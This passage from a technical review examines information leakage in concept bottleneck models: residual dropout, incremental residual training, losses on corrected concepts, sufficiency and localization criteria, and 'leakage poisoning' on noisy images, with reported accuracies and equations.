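The digit experiment gives the claim some indirect support. As in the exclusive-or task, exact independence would cap accuracy at that of the best bottleneck, and this accuracy was very low for the linear models. The claim therefore holds when the concepts are complete and the label predictor is restricted.

### Dropping the residual during training

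A simpler way to limit reliance is to remove the residual at random during training, so that the label predictor has to learn to work without it. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, with a model called CREAM. The model's designer specifies which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each class. The residual is optional and has one number per class. They recommend dropping the whole residual with a probability of about 0.8 during training. A user can also drop it at test time.

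The table gives their accuracies for a linear classifier with the true concepts and for CREAM with and without a residual.

| Task | True concepts | CREAM without residual | CREAM with residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 8 concepts | 60.0% | 57.1% | 92.4% |
| Clothing, 11 concepts | 100% | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Bird species, 112 concepts | 100% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| Smiling faces, 7 concepts | 84.5% | 80.7% | 80.9% |

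The residual matters most for the clothing task with eight concepts, because those concepts leave out the seasonal attributes that separate some garments. On this task, CREAM matched the accuracy of an unrestricted network even when p was close to 1, which Kalampalikis and colleagues call surprising. With complete concepts, raising p reduced accuracy slightly.

The loss function helps explain the surprise. On average, dropout minimises

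p × (label loss without the residual) + (1 − p) × (label loss with the residual).

The second term does not limit what the residual contributes when it is present. A label predictor with several layers can learn to use the concepts when the residual is zero and copy the residual otherwise. Changing p then changes how quickly the model learns each behaviour, but not the best solution. CREAM usually has a single-layer label predictor, which makes this harder because it must use the same concept weights in both cases. Even so, a strong residual can outweigh the concepts, and CREAM keeps the residual fixed during an intervention.

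Kalampalikis and colleagues measure reliance by Concept Channel Importance (CCI), the concepts' share of the model's total predictive capacity:

CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_r).

Here φ_c and φ_r are the importance of the concepts and the residual. Each is the average of how much the channel improves predictions on its own and how much it improves them when the other channel is already available. The researchers recommend a CCI above 0.5.

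For an ideal model, these improvements equal mutual information. With CIFAR-100 superclasses and positions, φ_c is 4.32 bits and φ_r is 2.32 bits, so the CCI is 0.65. The model passes the threshold although its SIS is only 20%. If the residual held the complete class, the CCI would fall to 0.33, because the superclass would add nothing once the residual was available. CCI therefore falls both when the residual duplicates the concepts and when it adds new information, and a single value can't distinguish the two cases.

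In the experiments, higher dropout raised the CCI, and models with a higher CCI gained more from corrections. On the bird images, CREAM kept nearly the same accuracy after losing up to 55% of its concepts. With dropout at p = 0.8, the CCI stayed above 0.5 even with about 90% of the concepts removed, while at p = 0.1 it fell below 0.5 once about 40% were removed.

Some evidence suggests that CREAM's residual mostly carries information the concepts lack. In the clothing task with eight concepts, the residual outputs for "T-shirt" and "shirt", which the concepts can't tell apart, varied widely between images, while those for "trouser" and "dress", which the concepts identify, were nearly constant. But an output that is high only for T-shirts also indicates that the garment is a top, which is one of the annotated concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues found no clear structure in the correlations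 between residual and concepts, but correlations can miss non-linear duplication.

Debot and Marra compared a version of dropout with their own penalty on CelebA. Dropout raised the SIS less, and only as far as it could without reducing accuracy. The comparison may have put dropout at a disadvantage. Dropout sets residuals to zero in training, but by their description, models without the SIS penalty receive the average residual in bottleneck mode. Unless that average is close to zero, the test gives the dropout models a replacement they were not trained with.

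### Fitting the concepts first

Another approach trains the concepts to predict the label as well as they can alone and lets the residual correct only what remains. The hybrid post-hoc models of Yuksekgonul and colleagues do this in two stages, with the concept-based predictor frozen before the residual is fitted. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead alternate within each batch:

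1. The model predicts the label from the concepts alone, and the label loss updates only the concept classifier.
2. The model adds the residual's scores, and the label loss updates only the residual and its classifier.

Because the second update can't change the concept classifier, the concepts never lose influence to a residual that learns faster.

This order also removes one incentive for copying. Let p_k be the probability that a linear concept classifier gives to class k, and let t_k be 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Once the classifier has minimised its cross-entropy, every concept score c satisfies

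Σ (p_k − t_k) c = 0,

where the sum runs over the training images. When the residual's weights start at zero, the gradient for a new unit r is the same sum with r in place of c. If r merely copies a concept score, the gradient is zero and training gives the copy no weight. Regularisation makes this only approximately true, and in the alternating version it holds only after the concept classifier has converged.

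However, fitting the residual last guards only against redundant copies of a concept. In the bone-spur example, if the copies are more accurate than the concept classifier on some training images, they help correct its errors. The residual therefore learns them, and they can later counteract a user's correction. Such copies were probably the source of the residual's gains on the knee and voted bird data.

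Shang and colleagues go further by turning the residual into named concepts. Their concept scores come from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and each residual unit measures how well an image matches a learned vector. The method replaces these vectors one at a time, drawing each new vector towards the text representations of candidate concepts such as "nectar" or "rough", until no unlabelled residual remains.

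The finished model used 387 concepts, 15 of them found in this way. It reached 67.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 53.8% for a post-hoc bottleneck, 66.8% for a hybrid bottleneck with an unlabelled residual, and 70.0% for a linear classifier on the full CLIP representation. Replacing the residual with named concepts therefore need not reduce accuracy. But a vector that lies near "nectar" may also encode other features that help to identify a class, in which case the leakage would move from the residual into the concept scores.

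Debot and Marra found that an adaptation of the two updates raised the SIS only slightly on CelebA. They left out the conversion into named concepts, so they tested only the training order. The small increase is unsurprising because the second update rewards the residual for every prediction it improves.

### Training with corrected concepts

Designers can also train models directly to respond to corrections. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a second label loss, computed after replacing all predicted concepts with their annotations and updating the residual to match. On bird images with 22 attributes, the accuracy of a model with 500 residual units trained without this loss hardly changed as the researchers corrected more concepts. With the loss, corrections raised accuracy about as much as they did with 20 residual units.

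In the main experiments, which used 20 residual units, the extra loss did not clearly reduce accuracy. Before any corrections, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 68.2% on the same bird task and changed by less than one point on the other three tasks. But correct concepts never contradict the true label, so a residual that identifies the class on a training image satisfies this loss without any help from the concepts. Only images where the residual is wrong or uncertain push the network to use the concepts, and there may be few of these if the network fits its training data closely.

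## Whether leakage should be removed when concepts are incomplete

Espinosa Zarlenga argues against eliminating leakage because a model with an incomplete concept set needs some to be accurate, and the right kind doesn't stop a user's corrections from working. His disagreement with Zabounidis and colleagues is partly about terminology, since he counts everything a residual adds about the label as leakage. But he also proposes a different method, which trains the model on corrected concepts and doesn't penalise dependence.

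### The argument for leakage

His argument has four premises:

1. Concept sets in real applications are usually incomplete, so the input contains information about the label that the concepts lack.
2. The label predictor can use this information only if something other than a pure representation of the concepts carries it. By his definition, that is task leakage.
3. People strongly dislike losing accuracy, even in exchange for a model that is easier to interpret.
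4. Leakage does not have to make interventions ineffective.

He concludes that designers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. His definition implies that leakage is needed when concepts are missing. The preference for accuracy is more contentious. He calls it a weak assumption and cites user studies, but Parisini and colleagues nearly reach the opposite conclusion. They advise designers to train increasingly complex label predictors on the true concepts. If none is accurate enough and no further annotations are available, they consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based model. They mention residuals as a possible remedy, but warn that the model may then bypass its concepts.

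On bird images with only 22 of the 112 attributes, Espinosa Zarlenga found that several leaky models responded to corrections about as well as, or better than, an independently trained bottleneck. One was a concept embedding model (CEM), which computes a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept from the image and mixes them. A correction selects one of the two vectors. The image generators of Ismail and colleagues also mix two such vectors for each concept.

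Other leaky models, including a hybrid with 500 unlabelled units, did not improve with corrections. With all 112 attributes, these models did improve, though less than the independently trained bottleneck. Leakage can therefore keep corrections from helping, especially when concepts are missing.

### Sufficiency and localization

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, and assumes that the representation Ĉᵢ of each concept i consists of a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention overwrites and a remainder Rᵢ that it leaves unchanged. R stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript −i for all concepts except i.

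- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). For someone who knows the concepts, the residual is as informative about the label as the whole input.
- **Localization:** I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ). The part that an intervention overwrites adds as much about the label to the rest of the bottleneck as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

For CIFAR-100, with the superclass as the only concept, sufficiency requires 2.32 bits and localization requires 4.32. If the model predicts superclasses correctly, the three residuals from the earlier example score as follows:

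| What the residual holds | What it adds to the superclass (bits) | What the superclass adds to it (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Position within the superclass | 2.32 | 4.32 |
| Superclass only | 0 | 0 |
| Complete class | 2.32 | 0 |

The complete class is sufficient but not localized, because the superclass adds nothing to a residual that already contains it. Localization is thus itself a form of separation. When the label determines the concept, as a class determines its superclass, the concept adds

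I(Y;C|R) = H(C|R) = H(C) − I(C;R),

while localization requires I(Y;C), which here equals H(C). The shortfall is exactly I(C;R), the quantity that a mutual-information penalty is meant to reduce. In this case, a residual that is benign in the exact sense shares no information with the concept.

With several concepts, localization can be much weaker than independence. If the model represents the superclass by 20 yes-or-no units, any 19 of them determine the last. Each unit then adds no information to the other 19, so both sides of the condition are zero, and even a residual that copies everything satisfies it. The condition is useful here only if the designer treats the 20 units as one concept.

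Corrections may be ineffective even when leakage is benign, because the label predictor may not use the concept units. Espinosa Zarlenga makes this point and suggests that hybrid models may have this problem. Separate units for concepts and the residual don't ensure localization, because the residual units can still copy the concepts.

### A label loss with corrected concepts

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second label loss to the usual joint loss, much as *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* does. For a model with a separate residual, the total is

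L = L_label(f(g(x), r(x)), y) + λ_c L_concept + λ_int L_label(f(c, r(x)), y).

The last term is the label loss with every concept set to its true value. It requires only one more pass through the label predictor, and adding it to a CEM lengthened training by about 10%.

He proves that this term promotes sufficiency. With cross-entropy and a flexible enough label predictor, its lowest possible value for a given residual is

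H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

Training can't change H(Y|C), so it can lower this value only by increasing what the residual adds about the label.

The proof does not extend to localization. H(Y|C,R) is zero whether the residual holds the position or the complete class, so the term doesn't favour either. Espinosa Zarlenga relies instead on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler solutions. The label predictor already receives the correct concepts, so he expects the network to encode only what is missing, which he considers simpler than encoding the concepts again.

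As evidence, he trained a network on the 22-attribute task without a concept loss. The additional term overwrote 22 of the network's units with the true attributes. The trained network responded to corrections, and its 22 units came to predict their attributes with a mean ROC-AUC of 80.8%. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 50%. The experiment shows that attribute information moved into the intended units, but not that the other units lacked it, which localization also requires.

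Copying the superclass into the residual is not obviously the more complicated solution. A residual that holds only a class's position within its superclass has to treat an otter and a rabbit alike, because each is third in its superclass, even though they look quite different. A network pretrained on photographs may learn to encode the complete class more easily.

### The test on bird images

The main test used a hybrid bottleneck with 22 annotated units, 500 unlabelled ones and a linear label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga compared it with an independently trained bottleneck with only the 22 attributes.

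| Measure | Independently trained bottleneck | Hybrid with the additional loss |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Mean concept ROC-AUC | 93.90% | 93.65% |

The hybrid also had higher accuracy, averaged over different numbers of corrections. To see whether it used the concepts in the same way as the bottleneck, he listed the five units with the largest weights for each species. The hybrid shared 4.31 of these with the bottleneck on average, compared with 2.01 when he trained it without the additional loss. Two bottlenecks trained with different random seeds shared 4.45.

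The overlap shows that the largest weights belong to similar concepts, but it does not measure the residual's total contribution. Suppose five concepts have weights of 1, all 500 residual units have weights of 0.1, and every concept and residual unit varies between 0 and 1. The concepts have the five largest weights but can change a species' score by at most 5, while the residual can change it by up to 50.

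Some of the hybrid's accuracy gain may also come from a second estimate of the annotated attributes rather than from information about the missing ones. On the 22-attribute version of the bird dataset, Parisini and colleagues reached 83.6% accuracy with a multilayer label predictor that received the true attributes. A linear predictor may do worse, but the bottleneck's 47.61% probably reflects wrong attribute predictions as well as missing attributes. Localization rules out such a second estimate, but the ordinary label loss rewards it because the loss is computed from predicted concepts rather than true ones.

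Espinosa Zarlenga reports the same trends on four more tasks, including animal photographs with nine of 85 attributes and bird images with all 312 noisy attributes. On scene photographs with 717 classes and about 20 images each, he also trained versions that randomly dropped 75% of the residual units. He did this to stop the residual from memorising training images and to make the label predictor rely more on the concepts.

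He uses the bird results to question whether leakage makes models less interpretable. He argues that critics rarely define interpretability in a way that evidence could refute, and that by common measures, such as concept accuracy and label weights, his leaky model is as good as the bottleneck. Parisini and colleagues do offer a definition, under which a model is interpretable if a user can trace its output uniquely to meaningful concepts. A hybrid that draws on 500 unlabelled units doesn't meet it.

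Espinosa Zarlenga also replies that, when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can only partially explain its predictions, so users may as well have the more accurate model. This argument doesn't distinguish explaining the correct label from explaining the model's prediction. A bottleneck that receives only "aquatic mammals" can't explain why the photograph shows an otter, but the superclass fully accounts for the model's guess. With a residual, the concepts may not fully account for the guess either.

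### The same loss in the 2023 benchmark

The semi-independent training that Zabounidis and colleagues used already includes nearly the same loss, because it always gives the label predictor annotated concepts. The main difference is that Espinosa Zarlenga also keeps the ordinary label loss on predicted concepts. He notes that his method approaches independent training of a bottleneck as λ_int grows. For a model with a residual, it approaches semi-independent training.

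This loss evidently doesn't reliably produce localization, since it didn't prevent the residual in the benchmark's plain residual model from duplicating the superclass. On CIFAR-100, random superclasses lowered that model's accuracy only from 60% to 59%.

The result is consistent with the claim that leaky models can benefit from corrections, because correct superclasses raised the same model's accuracy from 60% to 72%. To see how both can happen, suppose the residual gives an otter photograph a score of 10.0 for "otter", 10.2 for "rabbit" and at most 5 for every other class, and the superclass adds 2 to each of its members. The correct superclass changes the prediction from "rabbit" to "otter". A random superclass usually contains neither animal, so it leaves the prediction unchanged. If the residual scored "rabbit" 4 points above "otter", even the correct superclass would not change the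 prediction.

Correct concepts can therefore help with close decisions even when the residual makes most predictions by itself. Espinosa Zarlenga tests only correct concepts, so his results don't show how often a confident residual would override the concepts. His bird models might also depend more on their concepts than the CIFAR-100 model did, since the tasks, networks and residual sizes differ. Running his models with random concepts would show how much they depend on their concepts.

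The benchmark's mutual-information model combined the corrected-concept loss with a penalty on dependence. On CIFAR-100, its predictions followed the superclass far more closely with no loss of task accuracy, so of the models compared, it comes closest to benign leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga says that designers might optimise localisation directly where they can estimate the mutual information, though he expects this to be intractable for large, unconstrained representations. The corrected-concept loss and the penalty can therefore work together, with the loss promoting sufficiency and the penalty promoting localisation.

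### When a correction erases the leaked information

Parisini and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that leakage harms interventions. They trained bottlenecks without a residual, replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, and measured how far each model's accuracy fell below that of a label predictor trained directly on true concepts.

Two models, trained with different weights on the concept loss, classified pictures of simple coloured shapes. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. Replacing their predicted concept scores with the true values left one model at 100% label accuracy but reduced the other to about 33%. Every predicted score was on the correct side of 0.5, so the replacement changed only the exact values, and the second model had evidently encoded the label in those values.

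Across eight tasks, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the accuracy lost in this way ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on the coloured shapes, and was 0.72 on the bird images. The models also differed in concept-loss weight and type of concept score, so the correlations alone don't prove that leakage caused the losses. In a separate comparison, removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 kinds of model.

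Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger of leakage with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its concepts include tumour grade but not whether the cancer has spread to other organs. If the grade score also contains some information about that spread, a doctor who corrects the grade removes that information, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

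These findings are compatible with benign leakage, because a separate residual would survive the correction. Espinosa Zarlenga likewise says that interventions must not destroy the leaked information. On the animal photographs with nine attributes, his loss made ordinary bottlenecks more accurate than independently trained ones, but their accuracy dropped when he began correcting concepts.

The CEM results of Parisini and colleagues support his claim about interventions more directly, since CEMs with severe leakage could lose no accuracy when given true concepts. But he takes good interventions as a sign that a model uses its concepts properly, while they conclude that interventions don't measure leakage in CEMs.

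Parisini and colleagues also found that training on corrected concepts can make interventions look better than they are. During such training, a CEM often receives the vector that matches a concept's true state, so it can learn to put more information about the label into that vector than into the other. When a user later selects the matching vector, accuracy rises partly because of this extra information. They call this effect alignment leakage and found it on two of five datasets, one of them the bird images. It can't affect a hybrid in the same way, because correcting a concept there doesn't change what the residual contains.

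### Leakage poisoning

A residual that doesn't change when concepts are corrected can cause a different problem when images differ from the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* by adding noise to test images, among other changes. Noise that distorts an image also distorts its residual, and correcting the concepts doesn't repair it. The label predictor then combines correct concepts with a residual unlike any in its training data. The researchers call the resulting errors leakage poisoning.

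Image noise cannot affect a plain bottleneck's label prediction once a user has corrected every concept, because the label predictor then receives the same values for a noisy image as for a clean one. In the experiments, its accuracy on noisy and clean images converged as more concepts were corrected. A CEM remained much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, even with every concept corrected.

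Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose that, after a correction, a model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that uses only the corrected concepts. For the CIFAR-100 superclasses, that minimum is 20% accuracy.

Separation can help a model meet this standard. In the linear CIFAR-100 model described earlier, the superclass adds 100 points to the score of each of its classes, and the position residual changes the scores of all superclasses in the same way. The predicted class therefore stays in the corrected superclass however extreme the residual becomes, and accuracy is still 20% if noise makes the position meaningless. A residual that encodes the complete class can select a class from the wrong superclass.

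But a penalty on dependence doesn't guarantee this protection, because it acts only on training images, and a label predictor with several layers may respond unpredictably to unfamiliar residuals. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared no models with such a penalty, so their experiments don't show how much decorrelation would help.

Their own remedy, MixCEM, reduces the residual's influence when the model is unsure of a concept. It gives each state of a concept a fixed vector, which is the same for every image, and adds a residual vector computed from the image:

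concept vector = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × residual vector.

Here p is the predicted probability of the concept, and H(p) is its entropy in bits. The model keeps 92% of the residual at p = 0.99, 12% at 0.7, and none at 0.5. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on unfamiliar images, so the model tends to keep less of the residual on them. Training also drops residual vectors at random and includes a label loss computed from only the true concepts and fixed vectors, so that the label predictor can work without the residual. MixCEM limits reliance on the residual but does not remove the residual's dependence on the concepts.

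On clean bird images with 22 attributes, MixCEM and a CEM were almost equally accurate, at 74.5% and 74.4%. With noise in 5% of the pixels and no corrections, their accuracy fell to 29.7% and 24.1%, respectively. MixCEM's advantage was larger after corrections. On noisy animal photographs with few concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report improvements of up to about 48% over a CEM and 41% over a version of the CEM trained specifically for interventions. On clean images, MixCEM was at most 1.4 points less accurate than the CEM across six tasks.

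MixCEM fell short of the minimum standard on noisy images from CIFAR-10, where a pretrained model had supplied error-prone concept annotations. When concepts were incomplete, corrections did not always restore the accuracy MixCEM had on clean images. The method also depends on MixCEM being uncertain about unfamiliar images. If it is confident but wrong, the residual keeps most of its influence.

In his 2026 defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can severely weaken interventions when the data change. He calls such safety concerns legitimate, but replies that shortcut learning, in which a network relies on accidental patterns in its training data, affects neural networks in general, not just concept-based models. This answers only part of the concern, because leakage poisoning that remains after every concept has been corrected occurs only in models that let image information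 bypass the concepts. His earlier experiments show that a plain bottleneck avoids it.
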